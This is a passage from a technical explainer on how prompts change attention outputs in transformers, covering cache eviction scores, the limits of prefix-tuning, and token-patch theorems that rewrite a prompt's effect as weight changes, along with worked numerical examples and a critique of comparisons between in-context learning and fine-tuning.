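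The discrepancy is easy to see with redundant tokens. Suppose two prompt tokens have the same value *v* and a weight of 0.45 each, while the rest of the text has a weight of 0.1 and a value of zero. The output is 0.9*v*. Removing either prompt token shifts most of its weight to the other, so the output falls only to 0.82*v*. Removing both reduces the output to zero. Example reviews with identical formatting could behave this way, and testing them one by one would suggest that none of them mattered.

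Adding the tokens one after another avoids the gap, since the successive changes always sum to δ. But each token's change then depends on the order in which the experimenter adds the tokens to the calculation, even though their positions in the text stay the same. In the worked example, the token with the value (0, 1) changes the output by (−2/3, 2/3) if it is added first and by (−0.5, 0.25) if it is added second. Methods that attribute an effect to individual tokens have to deal with this order dependence.

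### Output error in cache compression

The main practical use of the one-token formula is in research on saving memory. When a language model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with the text. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Phi-3-mini, a small model whose weights take up about 7 GB but whose cache for 128,000 tokens takes up about 48 GB. Many systems therefore evict tokens, which means permanently deleting their keys and values.

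At the moment of eviction, evicting tokens is the same operation as removing a prompt from one layer. But a prompt study measures δ, while an eviction method is designed to remove the tokens whose absence makes δ as small as possible.

Earlier methods ranked tokens by attention weight. H2O, for example, keeps those that have accumulated the most attention so far. Goel, Park and colleagues (2025), in *CAOTE*, proposed to rank them by the length of the one-token effect instead:

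cⱼ = αⱼ/(1 − αⱼ) · ‖o − vⱼ‖

The method evicts the token with the lowest score. Goel and colleagues tested it on LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks such as question answering and summarisation. Llama 3.1-8B averaged 49.2 with a full cache. With a cache of about 2,000 tokens, H2O averaged 16.9 alone and 33.3 when combined with the new token score. SnapKV, which uses the attention from the last tokens of the prompt, improved only from 39.6 to 40.1. Taking the values into account thus helped more where the original ranking was worse.

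These results support the general idea of including values more strongly than they support the exact formula. The combination with H2O replaces αⱼ with accumulated attention, so its score is not the exact change in output for any one query. Goel and colleagues also tried a version that needs less computation because it replaces *o* with the plain average of all values. With the same cache size, it did slightly better than the original, scoring 34.1 with H2O and 40.7 with SnapKV.

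The formula assumes that one token is evicted at a time, but the experiments evicted 128 at once. Zhang and colleagues examined the effect of this assumption. Finding the set of *k* tokens whose joint removal changes the output least is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in all cases. They therefore evict the *k* tokens with the smallest individual effects. They prove that this choice comes within a constant factor of the best possible one if *k* times the largest weight among the candidates is below one and the vectors o − vⱼ lie in a common cone, so that their effects can't cancel completely.

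Zhang and colleagues found that the cone condition held in 91% of the combinations of layer, head and query position they checked in Llama-3.1-8B and in a long-context version of Mistral-7B, and in 77% of those in Qwen2.5-7B. It often failed in the earliest layers, and in Qwen's first four it held in fewer than 10% of cases. The guarantee is also loose, with a typical factor of 10 to 12. But when they searched small sets exhaustively, the set chosen by individual effects was usually no more than 16% worse than the best one.

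Their method scored higher than SnapKV on RULER, a synthetic test of long-text abilities. With 128,000 tokens of text, Llama-3.1-8B scored 82.0 using their method and only 5% of the cache, 79.6 using SnapKV, and 84.8 using the full cache. The corresponding scores for the Mistral model were 85.4, 77.7 and 89.0.

One-token effects can therefore rank unimportant tokens well even though they don't add up to the joint effect. This does not justify summing them to measure a prompt, because the guarantee covers tokens with little weight and a prompt often has a large share of the weight. Even the two prompt tokens in the worked example violate the first condition, since the largest weight is 0.5 and two times that is not below one.

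Eviction studies also show that a small share can have a noticeable effect. *MomentKV* (Li, Li and Lan, 2026) measured the evicted tokens' share and the change in output separately, using LLaMA-3-8B on texts of 4,096 tokens, of which H2O kept 128. The evicted tokens' share averaged less than 0.08 across the network, but the output changed by more than 20% of its length on average, and by more than 60% in some of the first layers. The average value vector of the evicted tokens was almost at right angles to that of the retained ones.

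If the two averages were at right angles and equally long, a share of 0.08 would change the output by about 12%, not 20%. The evicted tokens' average must often have been longer, or heads with larger shares must have raised the mean. Attention sinks are a plausible cause of the difference in length, since H2O tends to keep them and their value vectors are short. The near-right angles may be specific to eviction. Li and colleagues argue that they arise because H2O keeps tokens whose keys match recent queries and discards the rest. Five example reviews and a new one aren't separated by such a selection.

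An evicted token can't come back, so its effect on later queries matters too. Zhang and colleagues sum the squared effects over the last eight tokens of the text. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) has the model generate several short continuations and measures the effect of deletion on the queries in them. Later queries matter for prompts too, because an instruction about how to end an answer may barely change the attention output at the first generated token but change it considerably fifty tokens later.

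### Prefix-tuning and the limits of a prompt

The identity is older than the work on cache eviction. In *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), Li and Liang described a way to adapt a language model without changing its weights. Training adjusts a small number of extra vectors, which every attention layer treats as additional keys and values before the text. The method performed about as well as adapters, which are small trainable modules inserted between the layers, while training far fewer parameters.

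He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, wanted to know how the two methods were related. They rewrote the head's output with a prefix as

h ← (1 − λ) h + λ Δh

where *h* is the output without the prefix and Δh is what the head would output if it attended to the prefix alone. In the notation used here, these are o_rest and o_prompt. This showed that a prefix works much like an adapter, since both add a computed vector to an existing one. The difference is that an adapter leaves the original vector at full strength, while a prefix also scales it down by 1 − λ.

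They also noted that with *l* prefix vectors, Δh is always a combination of the same *l* value vectors, whatever the input. This is also true of ordinary text prompts, because the causal mask keeps the question from affecting the prompt's value vectors. In any given layer, o_prompt is therefore a weighted average of the same vectors for every question, and only the weights vary. With a prompt of 200 tokens and heads of, say, 128 dimensions, those vectors can span the whole space, so their number doesn't really restrict o_prompt. But an average can't be longer than the longest vector in it, however many tokens the prompt has. δ varies more than o_prompt does, because it also depends on o_rest.

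In 2023, Petrov and colleagues derived a stronger limit from the same mathematics. For two tokens *i* and *j* in the remaining text, the ratio of their attention weights is exp(sᵢ − sⱼ), which does not involve the prompt. A prefix can take weight away from all the words of the new review, but it can't make the colon attend less to "dull" and more to "film" in the same layer. Petrov and colleagues concluded that a prefix can only bias the layer's output in a fixed direction. They argued that prompts and prefixes can bring out skills the model already has, but may fail at new tasks that require new attention patterns. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) cites their work for the similar point that prefix-tuning does best with little training data, when it guides the model towards a mix of tasks from its original training.

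The limit applies to the same-input difference in any layer and to the re-run difference in the first layer (with unchanged position codes), but not to the model as a whole. The ratio stays constant only as long as the query and the keys of the remaining text do. In a complete run, a prompt changes these from the second layer on, and the ratio can change with them. The direction of o_prompt is strictly fixed only if the prefix is a single vector; with several, it varies with the query.

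The identity also implies that no prefix leaves a head's output unchanged for every input, which *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* proves. The softmax never gives the prefix a weight of exactly zero, so the output stays unchanged only when o_prompt equals o_rest. The two can't be equal for every input. When the query token stands alone, o_rest is its own value vector, which can grow without limit as the input varies, while o_prompt stays within the range of the prefix's values. The difference can be zero for one question, as the worked example showed, but that doesn't guarantee it will be zero for others.

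The prompt share rises with the prompt's length, so a long prompt may leave the question with little effect on the output. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves three results about length for prompts made of real tokens rather than trained vectors. Prompts much shorter than the task usually don't enable a model to solve a task it couldn't otherwise solve. With prompts much longer than the task, the model usually gives the same answer to all questions that have the same length and the same last token. Prompts whose length is proportional to the task's length avoid both problems.

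These theorems are about answers, not attention outputs, but the identity suggests how the second problem could arise. In the first layer, the query depends only on the last token and its position. If λ is close to one, the head's output is close to o_prompt, so the other words of the question hardly affect it.

Trained models can avoid this by giving the question higher attention scores. Llama-3.1-8B scores 84.8 on RULER with 128,000 tokens of text, which it could not do if it ignored what each question asked. Yu and colleagues describe their experiments as minimal demonstrations, so the theorem is better evidence of what can go wrong than of what usually happens with today's long prompts.

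### Choosing a measure

Several different numbers can measure the prompt's influence, but each leaves out some information. The table below uses the scores from the worked example, so λ is always 0.75 and the output without the prompt is always (1, 0). Only the values of the two prompt tokens change.

| Values of the prompt tokens | δ | Length of δ | Length relative to the output without the prompt | Length relative to the output with the prompt | Cosine between the two outputs |
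|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) and (1, 1) | (−0.5, 0.75) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) and (−1, 0) | (−1.5, 0) | 1.50 | 1.50 | 3.00 | −1 |
| (3, 0) and (3, 0) | (1.5, 0) | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.60 | 1 |

The prompt share, λ, is the same in every row, so it does not show any of these differences. It still helps explain the length of a difference vector. A head can produce a vector of a given length by attending heavily to a prompt whose values are similar to those of the other tokens, or by attending slightly to a prompt whose values are very different. Reporting λ together with the distance between o_prompt and o_rest distinguishes these cases.

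The length of δ does not show its direction, as in the last two rows. The length also depends on the scale of the layer, so a length of 1.5 in one layer may be a larger relative change than a length of 3 in another.

Dividing the difference by the length of the attention output corrects for scale, but the result depends on which output is the denominator. With the values (−1, 0), the relative change is 1.5 if the denominator is the output without the prompt and 3 if it is the output with the prompt. With the values (3, 0), the two figures are 1.5 and 0.6. The ratio can also become very large just because the denominator is small, which happens in heads that attend mostly to an attention sink.

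The cosine between the two outputs measures how far the prompt turned the output, but not any change in its length. In the last row, the prompt makes the output two and a half times as long, yet the cosine is 1, the same as in the row where nothing changes. Li and colleagues separate turning from stretching by splitting δ into a part parallel to o_rest and a part at right angles to it. In the first row, these parts are −0.5 and 0.75, so the prompt shortens the original component and adds a new one. The cosine between the difference vectors of two prompts shows whether the prompts change the output in the same direction. The outputs must be subtracted before any scaling, because scaling each one to length one first would change the direction of the difference.

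The length of δ relative to the residual stream is closer to what the next step of the block receives. The MLP's input is a normalised copy of *t* = *x* + *a*. With RMSNorm, a small change δ alters this copy by approximately

√d · δ⊥ / ‖t‖

before the learned scale, where *d* is again the number of entries in the vector and δ⊥ is the part of δ at right angles to *t*. If *t* has a length of 50 and δ has a length of 5 and is at right angles to it, the MLP's input turns by about 6 degrees. If δ is parallel to *t*, the input doesn't change at all. The simple ratio is 0.1 in both cases.

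A change with a small ratio can still have a large effect on the prediction, because later layers may respond strongly to particular directions. Hwang and colleagues therefore estimate how much the predicted probabilities change. They add up the changes that all layers make to the residual stream, then pass the sum through a linear approximation of the final normalisation and the vocabulary matrix. They used this estimate to choose which tokens to evict from the cache and compared the result with the attention-output score from Goel and colleagues. On RULER with 16,000 tokens, Llama 3.1-8B scored 75.0 with a full cache. At the lightest compression, it scored 74.8 with the prediction-based method and 74.3 with the attention-output score. At the strongest, it scored 52.5 and 40.6 respectively.

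Part of this advantage may come from the selection procedure, which updates the estimate as it adds tokens to the evicted set and so accounts for some of their interactions. The estimate leaves out how later attention layers and MLPs respond to the change.

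## Why can the difference be rewritten as a change to the MLP's weights?

The first step of an MLP multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, so changing the weights can have the same effect on the product as changing the input. Suppose a weight of 2 receives an input of 3, and a prompt raises that input to 6, which raises the product from 6 to 12. Without the prompt, the input stays at 3, but raising the weight from 2 to 4 also gives 12.

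Dherin and colleagues proved that the same exchange is possible for a whole MLP. From the difference vector, they compute a change to the weights, which they call a token-patch. The changed MLP produces the same output without the prompt as the original MLP does with the prompt. The token-patch is exact only for the query token from which they computed it.

### The smallest patch

The proof is easiest for a block without a residual connection or normalisation. Let *a* now stand for the attention output at the query token without the prompt, so that the output with the prompt is *a* + δ. The MLP multiplies this vector by its first matrix, *W* (with vectors written as columns), and everything that happens afterwards depends only on the product. Adding a matrix *M* to *W* therefore reproduces the prompt's effect if

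(W + M)a = W(a + δ)

The left side is the patched MLP without the prompt, and the right side is the original MLP with it. Cancelling *Wa* on both sides leaves

Ma = Wδ

This equation has many solutions. If the attention output has 2,000 entries and *W* has 8,000 rows, then *M* has 16 million entries, but the equation imposes only 8,000 conditions, one per row. Dherin and colleagues choose the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. They derive it with Lagrange multipliers, but working row by row gives the same answer:

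1. Row *i* of *M*, written *rᵢ*, must satisfy rᵢ · a = (Wδ)ᵢ.
2. Only the part of *rᵢ* parallel to *a* affects this dot product. A part at right angles to *a* would make the row longer without helping.
3. The shortest possible row is therefore (Wδ)ᵢ a / ‖a‖².
4. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared lengths of the rows, so the shortest rows together form the smallest matrix.

Written as one matrix, the result is

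M = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where aᵀ is *a* written as a row. Multiplying *M* by *a* gives *Wδ*, because aᵀa equals ‖a‖². The only requirement is that *a* is not zero.

All rows of *M* are multiples of the same vector, which means that the matrix has rank one. Its effect on any other input *u* is easy to calculate:

(W + M)u = Wu + (a · u / ‖a‖²) Wδ

If *u* is at right angles to *a*, the last term is zero and the patch changes nothing. If *u* is 2*a*, the patch adds twice as much as it does for *a*.

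The Frobenius norm of the smallest patch is ‖Wδ‖ / ‖a‖. Like the relative measures in the previous section, it can be large just because ‖a‖, the norm of the output without the prompt, is small.

In the earlier worked example, the output without the prompt was (1, 0) and the difference vector was (−0.5, 0.75). Suppose that *W* doubles the first entry of its input and leaves the second unchanged. Then *Wδ* is (−1, 0.75), and since *a* has length one, *M* has the rows (−1, 0) and (0.75, 0). Adding *M* to *W* gives a patched matrix with the rows (1, 0) and (0.75, 1). Without the prompt, the patched matrix maps (1, 0) to (1, 0.75). With the prompt, the original matrix maps (0.5, 0.75) to the same result. Both matrices leave the input (0, 1) unchanged, since it is at right angles to *a*.

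Other patches would work just as well for this query token. Any matrix *N* with *Na* = 0 can be added to *M*, and even the solutions of rank one form a large family. Dherin and colleagues prove that each of them has the form

(Wδ)wᵀ / (w · a)

where *w* is any vector that is not at right angles to *a*. With *w* = (1, 1), the patch has the rows (−1, −1) and (0.75, 0.75). It still gives (1, 0.75) for the input (1, 0), but it turns (0, 1) into (−1, 1.75). That the smallest patch leaves (0, 1) alone is thus a consequence of choosing the smallest patch, and it reveals nothing about how the prompt would affect a query token with that attention output. Such a token would have its own difference vector, which the equation for the first token does not predict.

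Innocenti and Achour give each position in the text its own copy of *W*, stack the patches to these copies into one tall matrix, and prove that this matrix still has rank one. The proof depends on using the last token on its own as the baseline for every position, which gives all the patches the same row vector. If each position had its own token as the baseline, the row vectors would differ and the stacked matrix could have a much higher rank.

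### A second correction for the residual connection

The difference vector affects a real block's output in two ways. It changes what the MLP computes, and it is also part of the residual stream, to which the MLP adds its result. Patching *W* corrects only for the first effect.

Let *t* be the vector in the residual stream after the attention layer adds its output without the prompt. With the prompt, this vector is *t* + δ. A patch built from *t* instead of *a* makes the MLP produce the same result *y* in both cases. The block then outputs *t* + δ + *y* with the prompt and *t* + *y* without it, so the outputs still differ by δ. A second correction, the bias patch, removes this difference by adding δ to the MLP's final bias, *b₂*.

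The example shows why both patches are necessary. Suppose *t* is (1, 0), δ and *W* are as before, and the rest of the MLP only replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Case | Stream before the MLP | MLP's result, including any bias patch | Block's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the prompt | (0.5, 0.75) | (1, 0.75) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Without the prompt, no patch | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Without the prompt, weight patch only | (1, 0) | (1, 0.75) | (2, 0.75) |
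| Without the prompt, bias patch only | (1, 0) | (1.5, 0.75) | (2.5, 0.75) |
| Without the prompt, both patches | (1, 0) | (0.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) |

Normalisation complicates the weight patch but not the bias patch. Innocenti and Achour give a general formula in which *f* is the complete input to the MLP without the prompt and *g* is the complete input with it:

ΔW = W(g − f)fᵀ / ‖f‖²

If the block normalises the stream before the MLP, *f* and *g* are the normalised copies. With RMSNorm and no learned scale, (1, 0) becomes (1.41, 0) and (0.5, 0.75) becomes (0.78, 1.18). The weight patch depends on the difference between these copies, (−0.63, 1.18), while the bias patch is still (−0.5, 0.75). If the prompt lengthens *t* without changing its direction, the weight patch is zero and the bias patch accounts for the whole effect.

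The bias patch resembles a steering vector, which an experimenter adds to the residual stream of a running model to change the model's behaviour. Both add a vector to the stream and change nothing else in the calculation. Dherin and colleagues also make this comparison, and relate the bias patch to the "task vectors" that Hendel and colleagues extracted from example prompts in 2023. However, an experimenter usually applies one steering vector to many inputs, whereas the bias patch comes from a single query token. A steering vector added after the block also does not affect that block's MLP, so it corresponds to the row with only the bias patch, which does not produce the correct output.

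### Models without biases

Many current models, including Gemma and Llama, have no biases in their MLPs, so there is no *b₂* to change. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, by Goldwaser and colleagues, therefore puts the second correction elsewhere.

In Gemma, the MLP multiplies its normalised input by two matrices, the gate matrix and the up matrix. It applies a nonlinear function to the gate matrix's product, then multiplies the result entry by entry with the up matrix's product. A third matrix, the down matrix, converts the result back to the width of the residual stream. Gemma then normalises this vector and multiplies each entry by a learned scale, *m*, before adding the vector to the stream.

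The gate and up matrices each need a rank-one patch like the one above, computed from the normalised inputs. The vector *h* that reaches the scale is then the same as it would be with the prompt, and changing the scale by

Δmᵢ = δᵢ / hᵢ

adds exactly δᵢ to entry *i* of the output. This works only if no entry of *h* is zero. It also produces extreme values when an entry is close to zero. If *h* is (1.4, 0.2) and δ is (−0.5, 0.75), the scale must change by about (−0.36, 3.75). If the second entry of *h* were 0.002, its scale would have to change by 375.

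Llama and Falcon do not normalise after the MLP, so the correction can go into the MLP's last matrix. If *y* is the vector that this matrix receives, the required change is

ΔW′ = δyᵀ / ‖y‖²

which has the same form as the patch to *W*. In the example, *y* is (1, 0.75), and ΔW′ has the rows (−0.32, −0.24) and (0.48, 0.36). Multiplying it by *y* gives (−0.5, 0.75), as required. Because the formula divides by the squared length of the whole vector and not by each entry separately, one tiny entry in *y* does no harm.

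A mixture-of-experts model contains several MLPs, called experts, in each block. A router selects some of them for each token and gives each selected expert *j* a weight *sⱼ*. If these weights add up to *S*, each selected expert has to add δ/S to its output. For example, with weights of 0.6 and 0.2, both experts add 1.25δ, which changes their weighted sum by 0.75δ + 0.25δ = δ. The proof takes the router's weights as given, but the prompt can change which experts the router selects. The router's matrix therefore needs an input patch too, which can be constructed in the same way as for *W*.

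In a parallel block, such as those of GPT-J, attention and the MLP both take the vector entering the block as input. If this vector is the same with and without the prompt, the MLP's computation is also the same. The weight change then doesn't need to correct the MLP's input and only has to add δ to its output, through either the output matrix or the bias.

| Block design | Example | Correction at the input | Correction at the output |
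|---|---|---|---|
| MLP with a final bias | The 2017 transformer | Patch the first matrix | Add δ to the bias |
| MLP without biases or a final normalisation | Llama, Falcon | Patch every matrix that reads the input | Patch the last matrix with δyᵀ/‖y‖² |
| MLP followed by RMSNorm with a learned scale | Gemma | Patch the gate and up matrices | Change each entry of the scale by δᵢ/hᵢ |
| Mixture of experts | Mixtral | Patch every matrix that reads the input | Make each selected expert add δ/S |
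| Attention and MLP in parallel | GPT-J | None | Change the output weights or bias so that they add δ |

Goldwaser and colleagues unify these cases with two definitions. A function is input-controllable if, for any two non-zero inputs *z* and *z* + Δz, some change to its parameters gives *z* the output that *z* + Δz had before. A function is output-controllable if, for any fixed non-zero input, some change to its parameters adds any desired vector to its output. Their general theorem splits the MLP into an inner function followed by an outer one. If the inner function is input-controllable, a change to its parameters can compensate for the difference in the MLP's input. If the outer function is output-controllable, a change to its parameters can add the δ missing from the residual stream. An exact patch exists when both conditions hold and the activations are non-zero.

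The result fails if a block applies RMSNorm after the MLP without a trainable scale. With *d* entries and a fixed scale, the output can't be longer than √d times the largest entry of the scale in absolute value, so two possible outputs differ by at most twice that amount. Attention has no such limit, so δ can be too large for a change to the MLP's weights to reproduce. Even a small δ usually can't be reproduced. For example, if the scale is (1, 1), every possible output has length √2, or about 1.41. Adding (−0.5, 0.75) to (1, 1) gives (0.5, 1.75), whose length is 1.82, so no change to the earlier weights can produce it. According to Goldwaser and colleagues, no real model has this design, so the case mainly shows that the theorem depends on where the trainable parameters are.

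### Numerical checks

The first checks used small transformers trained on linear regression. Each prompt has one hidden vector *w* and contains pairs of an input vector and its dot product with *w*. The model has to use these pairs to predict the dot product for a new input vector. Because *w* changes between prompts, the model cannot memorise the answer during training.

Dherin and colleagues tested a model with ten blocks, eight attention heads per block and internal vectors of 32 numbers. Its predictions from the full prompt matched those of the patched model without the prompt to about 10⁻⁶. Rounding errors could plausibly explain a difference this small. Innocenti and Achour ran a similar test on a five-block model, comparing the outputs of every block at several points during training. The outputs again matched closely, regardless of the random seed.

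Goldwaser and colleagues then ran the test on three language models: Falcon 7B and the 1-billion- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. One prompt asked for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. The original model received this prompt and generated the forecast. The patched model received neither the prompt nor the earlier text. Instead, new patches for each token accounted for the prompt and everything generated so far. At each step, the researchers checked whether both models ranked the same token first. They also recorded the largest difference between the two models' scores for any token, and the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' token probabilities.

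If the two models chose different tokens, the patched model had to continue with the original model's choice. This kept the comparison fair at later steps, because both models always had the same preceding text. The match rate therefore measures agreement one token at a time. In free generation, a single mismatch could change the rest of the sentence.

In float32, which stores about seven significant digits, every token matched in both model families. In bfloat16, which is common in practice but stores two or three digits, every token matched in Falcon but only 87.5% matched in Gemma. Gemma did worse because its patch requires dividing by *hᵢ*, which Falcon's does not. If *hᵢ* is 0.002 when the experimenter computes the patch but rounding makes it 0.003 when the patched model runs, the correction is 1.5 times as large as it should be.

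A more stable procedure for Gemma raised the match rate in bfloat16 to 100%. It relies on the down matrix as far as possible and changes the scale only at the end:

1. Compute the target, which is the MLP's original output with the prompt plus δ.
2. Among all vectors with the same root mean square as the down matrix's original output, find the one that comes closest to the target after normalisation and scaling.
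3. Apply a rank-one patch to the down matrix so that it produces this vector.
4. Change the scale to remove the error that remains.

The last step still divides by individual entries, but it now divides a small remainder instead of all of δ. Goldwaser and colleagues found that a simpler variant, which chooses the vector in step 2 without solving the minimisation problem, performed about as well but needed larger patches.

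They tested only five text prompts, along with some image contexts on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. Besides the Mars forecast, the text prompts were requests for a short explanation of a software bug for a medieval peasant, a 20-word statement about the meaning of life without the letter "e", a haiku about three siblings, and a rhyming couplet about the research itself. In the task without the letter "e", the original model violated the constraint, and the patched model closely reproduced its output distribution, including the error.

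The equality follows from a proof, so the experiment only has to show that the code and the number format are accurate enough. This makes testing only five prompts less of a problem, though five would be far too few to establish how a model usually behaves. The experiment does not show how large the numerical errors become for prompts of many thousands of tokens, or for answers longer than a sentence or two. The evidence from language models also comes from a group that overlaps with the original one. Dherin, Munn and Gonzalvo co-wrote both papers, and they work for Google, which develops Gemma. Innocenti and Achour were independent of that group, but they tested only small regression models. The lack of independent evidence from language models is a minor concern, because anyone can check the theorem in a few lines.

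### Is the result only algebra?

The proof doesn't require a trained model. If *W* and the attention layer contain random numbers, the model's answer after "Sentiment:" is meaningless with or without the five example reviews, but a token-patch still reproduces the effect of the examples exactly. The same is true if the examples have wrong labels and make a trained model worse. A patch exists whether or not a model learns from its examples, so the patch's existence can't explain why some models learn from them.

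The attention layer could also be replaced by any layer that outputs one vector with a context and another without it, even one that merely counts the words in the prompt and writes the number into its output. Dherin and colleagues accept this and say that their theorem also covers recurrent neural networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time. They trained a model with such a network in place of attention.

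Computing the patch also requires running the attention layer with the prompt, because the formula contains δ. The only other terms are *W* and *a*, so the patch contains no information about the prompt beyond δ. Once δ is known, it is easier to reproduce the prompt's effect by adding δ to the residual stream before the MLP. In the example with both patches, this changes (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.75), and the unmodified MLP then gives the correct output of (1.5, 1.5).

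The problem is especially clear in parallel blocks, where the MLP does the same calculation with and without the prompt because attention changes only what the block adds to the stream alongside the MLP's result. The theorem still represents the whole effect as a change in the MLP's weights. This change reproduces the output, but it can't describe what the prompt does to the MLP.

Where to put the patch is also partly a choice. Goldwaser and colleagues note that, in theory, changing only the last block could absorb the entire prompt. When they tried this, numerical errors reduced the accuracy, but patching just a few of the last blocks worked well. They prefer to spread the changes across all blocks because this keeps each one small. They also prefer changing matrices to changing the scale, since a matrix patch affects only inputs with a component in a particular direction. If patches in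 all blocks and patches in only the last few reproduce the same answers, we can't tell from the patches where in the model the prompt had its effect.

Dherin and colleagues reply to part of this objection by calling the weight change "implicit", meaning that the stored weights stay fixed while the model reads a prompt, but the output is the same as if they had changed. They also regard the theorem's generality as a strength. Earlier work that linked prompts to weight changes typically assumed linear attention or a single head, but the theorem's proof needs neither assumption. In the first version of their paper, they suggest that in-context learning may depend less on the details of attention than on the ability of ordinary neural networks to convert a change in input into a change in weights.

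This suggestion goes further than the proof. The theorem shows that the conversion is always possible, but not that in-context learning depends on it. If any layer that accepts a context could replace attention, the theorem doesn't explain why a good attention layer should lead to better answers than a poor one. The explanation has to come from δ, which the attention layer determines and the theorem takes as given. In their discussion of related work, Dherin and colleagues describe rank-one updates as the mechanism by which transformers implement in-context learning. Based on the theorem alone, "an exact description of the result" would be more accurate than "mechanism".

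Goldwaser and colleagues state that being able to compress a prompt into weights does not imply that the transformer runs a learning algorithm that does this. They call their framework a descriptive lens rather than a method for efficient inference, because the weight patches have to be recomputed for every token. They argue that the patches are more than rearranged algebra because the same changes can be written as steps of gradient descent, but that leaves open whether the patches resemble real training.

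The exact rewrite depends heavily on the restriction to one query token. Chen and colleagues proved in 2024 that standard transformers with linear attention can't convert a prompt exactly into their existing attention weights, and they added special bias terms to make the conversion possible. Dherin and colleagues present their theorem as a counterpoint, since a change to the MLP weights can reproduce the prompt's effect exactly. The two results don't conflict, because Chen and colleagues wanted weights that could replace the prompt for later inputs, whereas a token-patch has to reproduce only one output that the experimenter already knows.

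Independent responses have mostly been about the theorem's scope. In an early commentary, *In-Context Learning Demystified?*, Innocenti (2025) noted that the analysis covered only a single block and the generation of one token, limitations that Dherin and colleagues had listed themselves. Innocenti and Achour then worked on extending the theorem to later blocks and other positions, and Dherin and colleagues added a proof for complete stacks of blocks to a later version of their paper. The limit to one token at a time remains. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, which extends the theorem to modern designs, passed peer review and appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. None of this work answers the objection about interpretation, which applies even if the theorem is correct.

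The rewriting is useful mainly because it expresses a prompt's effect in the same form as a deliberate change to the weights. ROME, a method that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, edits individual facts in a language model by making rank-one changes to MLP matrices. Such changes can therefore alter a model's behaviour in specific ways, although a token-patch is not itself evidence that a prompt works like a ROME edit. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so an experimenter can compare its effect on the new review with the effect of the five examples. Unlike the existence of a patch, the result of that comparison is not guaranteed by algebra.

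## Does a prompt change attention outputs in the way that training would?

An experimenter can fine-tune a copy of the model on the five example reviews and then give it only the new review. The colon's attention output in this copy, minus its output in the original model without the examples, is a second difference vector, caused by training. If a prompt works like training, the two vectors should point in similar directions. Both are re-run differences because they come from complete runs of the model.

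### The argument from linear attention

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, argued that examples in a prompt act as a hidden form of fine-tuning. Their argument starts with a single matrix W₀ and the way gradient descent trains it. Gradient descent changes weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. For every training input *uᵢ*, it adds the product eᵢuᵢᵀ to the matrix. The error signal *eᵢ* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output, multiplied by minus the learning rate (the step size). After training, the matrix maps a new input *x* to

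(W₀ + Σ eᵢuᵢᵀ)x = W₀x + Σ eᵢ(uᵢ · x)

The last sum has the form of linear attention, with the training inputs as keys, the error signals as values and *x* as the query. Dai and colleagues apply this equivalence in the other direction, from attention to a weight update. Without the softmax, the examples' contribution to a head's output is the matrix Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ multiplied by the query, so the examples act like an update to a weight matrix. Dai and colleagues call the value vectors "meta-gradients" because they take the place of the error signals.

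The analogy to training is weakest where it treats value vectors as error signals. An error signal depends on the correct answer and points in a direction that reduces the loss. A value vector is *W_V* times the token's incoming vector, and nothing in the derivation makes it reduce any loss, since the derivation also works if *W_V* contains random numbers.

Dropping the softmax also hides a difference between prompting and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the key matrix can change the ratio between the attention weights of two words in the new review. A prompt can't do this in the first layer of a softmax model, so the two methods can't be exactly equivalent there. Whether they still have similar effects in a real model is an empirical question.

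### The first measurements

To answer it, Dai and colleagues introduced SimAOU, the similarity of attention output updates. Let *a₀* be the attention output at the last token for a question on its own, *a_P* the output with examples in the prompt, and *a_F* the output of the fine-tuned model without a prompt. Then

SimAOU = cos(a_P − a₀, a_F − a₀)

averaged over questions and layers. The definition does not say whether the output includes the residual connection.

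The experiments used GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters and six classification data sets. Four were about sentiment or subjectivity, one was about news topics (AGNews), and one was about whether a text supports a statement (CB). The prompts contained up to 32 examples. To keep fine-tuning comparable to prompting, it used the same examples in the same order, took one step per example, and changed only the key and value matrices.

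The average SimAOU was 0.186 for the smaller model and 0.225 for the larger one, compared with 0.002 and −0.001 for randomly generated updates. Dai and colleagues concluded that a prompt tends to change attention outputs in the same direction as fine-tuning.

A cosine of 0.186 corresponds to an angle of 79 degrees, which is much closer to a right angle than to zero, so "the same direction" overstates the similarity. Random updates are also an easy baseline. In a space of 2,000 dimensions, two random vectors typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so almost any shared influence produces a clearly higher score.

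Fine-tuning also improved accuracy much less than prompting did. On SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the smaller model scored 70.5% with neither, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with examples in the prompt. On SST5, which has five sentiment labels instead of two, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 39.3% to 39.5%. The measurements therefore compare successful prompting with training that sometimes had almost no effect on accuracy, even with the best of many learning rates.

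Prompting correctly answered 86% of the questions that fine-tuning corrected in the smaller model, and 89% in the larger one. The two methods often succeed on the same questions, but a prompted model with high accuracy will get most questions right whatever its mechanism. So if the two methods' effects inside the model are only weakly similar, this overlap doesn't show that they work the same way.

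### Normalising before subtracting

Dai and colleagues normalised the attention outputs before subtracting them. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) showed that this step can make unrelated changes look similar.

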